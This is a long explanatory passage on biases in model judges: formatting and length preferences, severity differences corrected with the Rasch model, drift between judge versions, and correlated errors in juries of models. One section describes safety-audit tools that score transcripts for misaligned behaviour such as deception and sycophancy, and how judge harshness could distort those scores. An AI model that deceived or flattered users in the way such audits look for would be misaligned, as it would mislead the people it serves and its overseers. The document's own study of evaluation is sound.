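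Feuer and colleagues studied only one benchmark and warn against assuming that every model-graded benchmark has the same preferences. Their judges also date from 2023 and 2024.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested somewhat newer judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for a fair judge and 1 for a judge that always chooses markdown.

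To test whether readers also preferred markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the same pairs, shown in random order.

| Judge | Style bias, all 50 questions | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
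| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | not measured | 57% | 43% |

Llama's many ties make its rate look closer to the human rate than it is. When it chose a side, it chose markdown in about 22 of 23 pairs. GPT-4o also called a few ties, and without them its rate is the same as the human rate, 57%.

Two people are a very small sample. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The margin of error on the 57% is 13 points, so the true rate could be 70%, which is still well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models.

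Some preference for markdown may be reasonable for technical answers, where headings and lists help readers find things. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had the maximum markdown preference score of +1.00. On creative writing, Gemini scored +0.25, Claude scored 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people's preferences vary by subject in the same way.

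"Style" means different things in the two lines of research. The instructions in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* define good style as varied, creative and conversational, and count unnecessary lists against an answer. A judge that followed them would often mark down the formatting that most of Soumik's judges preferred.

### Why length bias looks large in one test and negligible in another

A preference for longer answers was one of the first biases researchers reported in model judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on 23 answers padded with repetitive lists and found that GPT-4 resisted the padding much better than the other judges.

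Soumik paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions averaging 178 words. The expansions were supposed to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. A positive score means a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for length (+0.44), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12).

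These scores are based on the actual length of the answers, because 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the original. An earlier calculation used position instead, and the paper still states in a few places that all the judges preferred concise answers. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones may be chance.

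Nobody checked whether people also preferred the longer versions, and some readers may well want more than 64 words. In a second test, Soumik cut full answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the full version 88% to 100% of the time. This result shows that the judges don't favour short answers at the expense of content. It doesn't rule out length bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%.

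Norman and colleagues reached a very different result with 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. The correlation between length difference and verdict across ordinary MT-Bench pairs was below 0.011 for every judge. They recommend that developers stop prioritizing length bias when validating a judge on comparisons of this kind.

The test pairs explain part of the gap. Soumik's two answers have nearly the same content, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ a lot in quality, which leaves less for length to decide. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer:

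| Pair | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|
| Equal quality | 62.2% |
| Longer answer better by 3 in log-odds | 97.1% |
| Longer answer worse by 3 in log-odds | 7.6% |

On pairs of equal quality, this judge would score 0.622 − 0.378 = +0.24 on Soumik's scale, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On pairs of unequal quality, if the longer answer is better half the time, it wins 52.3% of the comparisons, and the score falls to about 0.05.

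Even 0.05 is more than four times the largest correlation that Norman and colleagues found. People also tend to favour longer answers, so a judge that copied human votes would probably show a stronger link with length than these 21 judges did, which suggests the measure misses something. A few extremely long answers can dominate a correlation based on raw length, and long, rambling answers from weak models could offset longer, fuller explanations from good ones. The calculation could also be responsible, because each pair appeared in both orders, and the two orders cancel out if the length difference isn't reversed along with the answers. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length bias.

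Zhou and colleagues tested judges on harder pairs, in which length or formatting favours the worse answer. They took pairs in which people had preferred one answer, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the other answer longer or better formatted and reduce the same feature in the preferred one. They measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge | Worse answer made longer | Worse answer better formatted |
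|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J 13B, a model trained for judging | 73.8% | 61.9% |

Some verdicts would have changed if the judges had simply graded the same text again, but probably not many for the best judges. When the rewriting added specific-looking detail instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only 1.7% of its correct verdicts.

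The true rates may be higher. To make sure the rewriting hadn't reversed which answer was better, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer humans had originally chosen. In Soumik's tests, that model favored markdown more strongly than any other and clearly favored longer answers. The filter therefore probably removed many of the pairs in which padding or formatting was most persuasive.

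Length bias should matter most when two models are close in quality, such as two versions of the same preference-tuned model. It could easily produce a lead of a few points, but it is unlikely to put a weak model far ahead of a strong one.

### Do separate marks help?

Reviewers showed the halo effect even though the journal's form had six questions. Scoring the criteria in the same response could make the problem worse for a model judge, because it reads its earlier scores before giving the next one. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues therefore also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Either the halo effect persists when criteria are scored separately, or the better models really were better on most criteria.

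Soumik tested whether scoring each quality separately brings a model judge closer to human opinion. One set of instructions had the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 and also give a verdict. Another required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third combined both methods and had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts differed. Soumik measured agreement as the share of 400 MT-Bench comparisons on which the judge and people gave the same verdict.

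| Judge | Plain instructions | Separate marks | Step-by-step analysis | Combined, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Separate marks alone changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. On LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges, separate marks lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. Step-by-step analysis helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more, raising its accuracy on that set from 74.0% to 87.0%.

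A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined instructions raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone lowered Claude's style bias to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which is still a strong preference for markdown.

The combined instructions also shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The list of criteria may be partly responsible, since long answers can easily earn marks for completeness and depth, and no criterion rewards brevity. But the list can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 with step-by-step analysis alone.

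Telling judges to ignore length does not reliably remove the bias either. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* explicitly told its judges not to favour longer responses, but they still ignored conciseness in their overall verdicts. Separate marks for each criterion revealed this, which a single verdict would not have done.

Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting, though neither was among the nine strategies tested. Using the same format looks safer, just as removing an author's name is safer than asking reviewers to ignore it. Differences in length are harder to remove because shortening an answer usually cuts some of its content, so benchmark designers have instead tried to correct for length statistically after the judge has voted.

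## Do some judges mark harder than others, and can that be corrected?

Some judges mark everybody harder than their colleagues do, and examination researchers worked out a statistical correction for this decades ago. Differences in severity don't affect a ranking if one judge marks every candidate, but they become unfair when candidates face different judges or when a mark has to reach a fixed standard.

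British doctors call harsh examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) measured the difference in a practical exam for physicians. Two examiners watched each candidate with the same patient and marked independently, so a persistent gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, candidate ability accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks, examiner severity for 12% and the choice of task for 1%. Correcting for severity would have changed a fail to a pass for 2.6% of all candidates and a pass to a fail for 1.5%.

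Training doesn't make judges equally severe. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* (Lunz, Wright and Linacre, 1990) covers 18 judges who marked microscope slides prepared by 217 candidates. The judges trained for three hours and agreed on the criteria, but their severity still differed far more than chance would explain.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Lunz and colleagues used the many-facet Rasch model, which splits each mark into separate contributions from the candidate, the task and the judge:

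log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold_k.

P_k is the probability of mark *k* and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it, so the left side is the log-odds of getting the higher of the two marks. The right side combines the candidate's ability, the task's difficulty, the judge's severity and a threshold. The threshold accounts for how hard that particular step is, since going from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than going from "poor" to "fair". All four are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares the candidate's ability with the task's difficulty and the judge's severity instead of with another candidate's ability.

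Suppose a harsh judge marks model A's answers to 100 questions and a lenient judge marks model B's. Each answer passes or fails, and the questions are equally hard, so difficulty and threshold can both be set to zero. Both judges also mark model C's answers.

| Model | Judge | Answers passed | Log-odds of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harsh | 55 of 100 | 0.20 |
| B | Lenient | 79 of 100 | 1.32 |
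| C | Harsh | 31 of 100 | −0.80 |
| C | Lenient | 69 of 100 | 0.80 |

B is well ahead of A on the raw marks. Both judges saw the same answers from C, so the 1.60-logit gap between C's two results must come from the judges. Subtracting 1.60 from B's log-odds gives −0.28, so the harsh judge would have passed only about 43 of B's answers, which puts B behind A.

Subtracting the raw gap of 38 passes would have given nearly the same result for B, but this method fails near the ends of the scale. A model with 20 passes from the lenient judge would end up with −18 passes, whereas correcting in log-odds gives about 5.

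In Lunz and colleagues' exam, two candidates scored 64 out of 75, but one had judges who were more lenient by 0.82 logits on average. Correcting for this put that candidate's ability at 0.85 logits and the other's at 1.67. The difference between the two abilities had a standard error of 0.48, so even a correction this large doesn't show which candidate was better.

### Why judges must mark some of the same work

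Without model C, nobody could tell whether B was good or its judge was generous. If we add 1 to the lenient judge's severity and 1 to the ability of every model that only this judge marked, the formula predicts the same marks, so we can't tell from the data which set of values is right.

The overlap can be indirect. If examiner 1 has worked with examiner 2, and examiner 2 with examiner 3, the model can compare all three. In the physicians' exam, the examiners from two consecutive sittings fell into 19 unconnected groups, but every set of three sittings the researchers tried linked all the examiners. Lunz and colleagues had each slide marked only once. They divided each candidate's 15 slides among three judges and rotated the judges so that every judge shared at least one candidate with every other. This saves work but assumes that a candidate is equally able on all the slides.

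Benchmark developers can usually have every judge mark everything. The judges' severity then affects all candidates' raw averages alike, and it matters only when someone compares the scores with a pass mark or another judge's results.

When every judge marks every competitor, there is also a limit to what severity can explain. At the 1994 Olympics, Oksana Baiul won the women's figure skating gold and Nancy Kerrigan the silver. Looney (1996), in *Figure Skating Fairness*, applied the Rasch model to the judges' rankings and put Kerrigan first. Severity can't explain the new order, because the same nine judges ranked all the skaters and a judge who assigns ranks can't be harsh to everybody. The order changed because the official rule used each skater's median rank, whereas the Rasch model uses all the ranks. *Objective measurement of figure skating performance*, on the same event, also attributes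 the choice of winner to the median rule, which failed to account for some judges' idiosyncratic marks.

### Twelve model judges mark the same essays

Model judges differ in severity, as the research on examiners predicts. In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's marks doesn't change this correlation, so a developer who used it to choose a judge would see almost no difference between the most lenient and the harshest.

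On four sets of English essays, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range tends to widen as judges are added, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still found 8 to 15 times as much variation among the models as among the human raters.

Two closely matched essay raters are a demanding standard, however, and other human panels are less uniform. Dividing the standard deviation of severity by that of the candidates' ability allows a rough comparison:

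| Judges | Spread in severity | Spread among candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 judges of microscope slides | 0.53 logits | 0.74 logits | 0.72 |
| 12 model judges, Brazilian essays | 64 points | 121 points | 0.53 |
| 1,259 examiners of physicians | 0.33 logits | 0.87 logits | 0.38 |

The model judges fall between the two human groups. The units differ, and Sunkavalli selected essays from across the range of human marks, so the ratios are only approximate. Still, they don't suggest that model judges are unusually far apart for judges who haven't trained together.

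Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people, and found no change larger than chance could produce. That test ranked the judges, not the essays, so it doesn't show that severity is harmless to the candidates. The audit found no good evidence that the halo effect was stronger in the models than in trained raters. Marking each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

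### How far a correction gets

To correct for a judge's severity, a developer can have it mark some essays that people have already marked, called anchors, and subtract the average difference from its marks. With 100 anchors, this reduced the typical error of Sunkavalli's judges from 191 points to 160. With only ten, it reduced the error to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting the same amount from every mark cannot remove.

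The effect on which essays passed was much larger. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human marks as correct. The correction cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

The Rasch model assumes that each judge is equally severe with every candidate, which may not be true of real judges. Sunkavalli's judges gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than human raters did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the human rater marked too generously. A check using the second rater of the English essays avoided this problem. It found the same compression of marks in two sets of essays, none in a third and the reverse in a fourth.

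Severity can also depend on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking guide, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (a rank correlation of 0.89). Rewording the English guide changed the order much more (0.56). A correction worked out under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong under another.

### When the judge is updated

Human severity is a fairly lasting trait. Among physicians' examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, estimates from two separate periods had a correlation of 0.60, despite the error in each. A model judge can change overnight when its developer replaces it. Sunkavalli compared five older judges with their successors on the same Brazilian essays:

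| Change of judge | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its average fall by 133 points with no change in the pupils' writing. Sunkavalli reached the models through a hosting service, so changes in the service's software could have contributed to the shifts. The service also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, which would prevent a school from re-marking old work with the same judge.

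The remedy is to keep a fixed set of essays and have both versions mark them. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

### Severity on a scale built by people

Developers also use models to label harmful text, and the severity of those models can be estimated too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested nine models on social media comments that people had already rated for hatefulness. The original researchers had built the hatefulness scale with the Rasch model, using 11,143 human raters and ten questions that ranged from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the values from the human ratings for the comments and questions, and estimated only each model's severity and thresholds.

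All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. A scale built from the models' ratings alone would not have shown this, because it would include no human raters for comparison. Comparing its ranking of the comments with the human scale's ranking wouldn't have shown it either, because the two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

A single severity estimate for each model was again too simple. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less likely than expected to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. They flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most of the models flagged comments about gay people less readily. Asking the ten questions in reverse order also made most models less likely to flag comments, and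 nearly halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next more hateful option.

### What a leniency of 81% means

Judges may differ in severity even when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with a verified answer and another model's attempt, and asked whether the attempt was right. They also varied how detailed the instructions were and how much the judges reasoned. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes.

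Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with brief instructions and 52.4% with detailed ones. Changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 percentage points. Less reasoning made no real difference.

These figures describe only the errors, so changes in them have a much smaller effect on the scores. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With a leniency of 81.3%, about 17 of them are undeserved passes and four are undeserved failures, which raises the tested model's score by 13 answers, or 2.2 percentage points. With a leniency of 52.4%, the two kinds of error almost cancel, so the detailed instructions would lower the score by about two points. A change of 56.1 points in leniency would move it by about four, which could still reorder two closely matched models marked by different judges.

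### Fitting several biases at once

If severity can go into a formula, so can other biases. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, a short workshop paper, combined the Rasch model for marks with an extended Bradley-Terry model for comparisons. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

(ability of A − ability of B) + position + length + family favour.

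This adds position and family to the kind of length correction that AlpacaEval uses. Katoch and colleagues fitted the formula to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and obtained these coefficients:

| Bias | Coefficient | Effect on two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | The first answer wins 45.9% of the time |
| Length | 0.163 | An answer longer by one standard deviation wins 54.1% |
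| Same family as the judge | 0.411 | The judge's relative wins 60.1% |

The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten switched order. If the corrections are right, some small leads on MT-Bench come from the judge's biases.

The paper gives the 95% interval for the position coefficient as −0.253 to +0.076, which would include zero and make the effect non-significant. The upper limit has almost certainly lost its minus sign, because intervals of this kind are normally symmetrical around the estimate, and an interval centred on −0.165 that starts at −0.253 would end at −0.077. The length interval, 0.058 to 0.268, does not have this problem.

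The family coefficient is harder to trust because the paper gives no interval for it and is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, GPT-4 favours models from its own provider, so a correction should lower their scores. But according to the main figure's caption, models affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections.

If GPT-4 was the only judge, as the paper indicates, every verdict on an OpenAI model would reflect both the model's ability and GPT-4's favour towards its own family, and the data could not separate them. Katoch and colleagues used ridge regularisation, which keeps the estimates small by penalising their squares, so the penalty would determine how much was attributed to each. Suppose a fair judge's verdicts give two OpenAI models strengths of 1 and 2. Abilities of 1 and 2 with no favour have a penalty of 1² + 2² = 5. Abilities of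 0 and 1 with a family favour of 1 fit the verdicts equally well, but have a penalty of 0² + 1² + 1² = 2. The software would choose the second explanation and report a bias that doesn't exist, because the OpenAI models were strong.

The paper also reports how much position bias varies "across judges", so the data may have included more than one judge. A second judge from another company would make it possible to estimate the family term, for the same reason that model C made it possible to estimate severity.

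### Scoring transcripts in safety audits

A judge's harshness largely cancels out when it compares two answers, but many safety audits have no second answer to compare. In Petri, for example, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model puts the tested model through simulated situations, and a judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic first demonstrated it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, covering behaviours such as deception and excessive agreement with the user.

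Anthropic describes a related tool, Bloom, which generates many scenarios for a single behaviour and has a judge score each transcript for the presence of that behaviour. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the judge uses a scale from 1 to 10.

A harsh judge raises all these scores and makes every model look less safe. This does little harm when the same version of one judge scores all the models, though the judge may still favour models from its own family. It matters when developers compare a new model with last year's published figure, or treat scores above a certain level as failures. If a judge puts 10% of a model's transcripts above that level, a replacement that is harsher by one logit would put 23% there, even though the model's behaviour was the same. On the Brazilian essays, harshness changed by 1.6 logits from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. The shift could be quite different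 on safety transcripts, but we can't assume it is zero.

People who audit models have an advantage over skating officials because they can save a transcript and have any number of judges score it later. Rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts with each new judge would measure the change in severity. It wouldn't correct for a change in the auditor model, which is like a change in the difficulty of an exam. A more persistent auditor will provoke more bad behaviour from the same model, and developers can measure that effect only by running the old and new auditors on the same model.

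### A leaning that every judge shares

The Rasch model detects a judge's bias from its disagreements with other judges. In *Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating*, Linacre (2002) examined the marks from the disputed pairs event at the 2002 Olympics for patterns that the skaters' skill and the judges' severity didn't explain. The Russian, Ukrainian, French and Polish judges shared a pattern, unlike the Canadian and German judges. This bloc was visible only because some of the nine judges marked differently. Linacre thought a correction would give the Canadian pair the gold, though other statisticians doubted it.

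If all the judges on a panel share a bias, such as the self-preference common to related model judges, it causes no disagreement among them, so the Rasch model counts it as ability. Collecting more marks from the same judges won't separate the bias from ability.

For 553 of their 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated as correct whatever verdict at least 90% of the judge set-ups had chosen. An error that nearly all the judges made would therefore count as correct, and the few that avoided it would get lower accuracy scores.

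Judges can also fit the Rasch model well but measure something different from what people value. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 small open models. The models' ratings distinguished good summaries from bad ones more reliably than the people's did (0.95 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), partly because there were more models than people. But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven largest models. In both comparisons, the summaries that people found hard to rate consistently were mostly different from the ones that were hard for the models.

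Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges tended to mark harshly, which could be detected only by comparing their marks with human marks. Human marks would be less useful for detecting a preference for long answers, because people tend to share that preference.

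## Does adding more judges cancel the bias?

Competition organizers who can't find an unbiased judge can appoint several biased ones and hope that their errors cancel. This works only if the judges make different errors.

Suppose each judge's error on an answer has two independent parts, one shared by all the judges and one individual, each with a standard deviation of one point. A single judge is then typically off by √(1 + 1) = 1.41 points. If we average nine judges, the individual part shrinks to a third of a point but the shared part stays at one, so the typical error is √(1 + 1/9) = 1.05 points, and with a thousand judges it would still be about one point.

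### The effective number of judges

If *r* is the correlation between two judges' errors, the average of *n* equally accurate judges is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the example, half of each judge's error variance is shared, so *r* is 0.5 and nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

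| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Upper limit | none | 5 | 2 |

The correlation covers only errors that vary between answers. If every judge marks every answer ten points too low, the formula's result doesn't change. A shared preference for bullet points does change it, because it raises the marks of only some answers.

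### Dropping the top and bottom marks

Many sports, including halfpipe, use a trimmed mean, which averages the marks left after dropping the highest and lowest. Suppose six judges would honestly give a run 83, 84, 85, 85, 86 and 87, but some of them give 97 instead.

| Judges giving 97 | Marks | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| One | 83, 84, 85, 86, 87, 97 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
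| Two | 83, 84, 86, 87, 97, 97 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| Three | 83, 85, 87, 97, 97, 97 | 91.0 | 91.5 |

Trimming removes most of a lone partisan's influence. The remaining half point comes from the 87, which would have been trimmed as the top mark without the partisan but now stays in the average. Against a bloc of three, trimming makes the result slightly worse, because it drops one of the three partisan marks and the lowest of the three honest marks.

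Trimming may also change how judges mark. Freeski halfpipe scores were a plain average of five marks until the 2018/19 season, when the sport introduced trimming, usually with six judges. In 29,383 marks from before and after the change, Krumer and colleagues found that judges' bias towards compatriots fell from 0.365 points to 0.125, a drop of 66%. The larger panel could explain a drop of at most 20%. Judges may want to avoid embarrassment, because the published results show which marks were trimmed.

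The evidence is weaker than the 66% suggests. The drop was not statistically significant overall, and in the women's finals the favour hardly changed (0.477 to 0.468). A year after trimming began, the sport introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges, which could also have discouraged partisan marks. In any case, a model judge that never learns which of its marks were dropped has no such reason to change its behaviour.

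Zitzewitz concluded that ski jumping and especially figure skating trim too much. Heavy trimming discards information and may make vote trading easier. A possible reason, based on the table, is that trimming removes most of what a judge gains by acting alone but not what a bloc gains by acting together. After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union dropped three of 12 marks at random, which Zitzewitz points out only adds noise. Trimming looks more useful where judges don't collude. Krumer and colleagues' earlier ski jumping study found no strategic voting, so trimming makes that sport fairer, according to the University of Tübingen's *German magazine features new study on professional ski jumping*.

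### A jury of smaller models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4 as a judge with a jury of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At the prices of the time, the jury cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4.

For factual questions, the judges and human annotators both checked answers against a reference. On three datasets, the jury's agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. But the jury's best single member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so most of the gain came from choosing better judges for this task, not from combining them. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its lowest kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

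The jury improved rankings more. On the Arena-Hard questions, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.78 for the jury, 0.73 for its best member and 0.67 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A jury works best when its members fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

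Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so human candidates would probably exceed those chance levels too. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. The accurate models a developer would naturally pick for a jury are therefore among the least independent. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking others. These judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

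When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

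Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula above to nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

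9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges.

Panels of five already averaged 1.96. The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The result was similar on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, as they do on many model-graded benchmarks. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. A developer would need human labels to identify the best judge and use it instead.

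Using judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation. In Kohli's main test, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Yang and colleagues likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

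However, the figure of two effective judges exaggerates how alike the models are. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and any group of raters often misses the majority label on those, which raises the correlation between their errors. Kohli simulated ten human raters by drawing labels at random from the hundred for each pair. These raters were independent by construction, yet they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges across three datasets. The models' 2.2 to 2.5 is roughly half that, a smaller shortfall than a comparison with nine implies.

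*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of question, and the effective number stayed between 1.97 and 2.23. It also compared how the models' votes split with how the hundred people's votes split. By that measure, the 32 models came as close to human opinion as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding more models of the same kind would raise that range to at most 2.4 to 4.0.

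Choosing judges whose errors differed helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that were less accurate individually but whose errors were less similar. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its effective size, a measure of diversity, by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

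### Modelling what the judges share

Giving the more accurate judges more weight recovers little of the loss. Kohli tried this and another established method, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead treat the marks as the product of several hidden causes, of which quality is only one. For numerical marks, the method has four steps:

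1. Calculate how each judge's marks relate to every other judge's.
2. Separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that move many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders, such as length.
4. Weight the judges by how strongly their marks follow the quality factor.

A second version, for verdicts and preferences, looks at how three groups of judges vary together. Neither needs answers with known scores.

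Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small open models on 12 datasets, and one of its two versions was the most accurate method on 11 of them. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to taking the most common mark. Relative to a plain average on the same dataset, the error fell by 9%, from 0.686 to 0.623. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the better version was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for averaging. In a set of marked peer reviews, one of the confounders CARE found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so the method seems to detect length without anyone specifying it.

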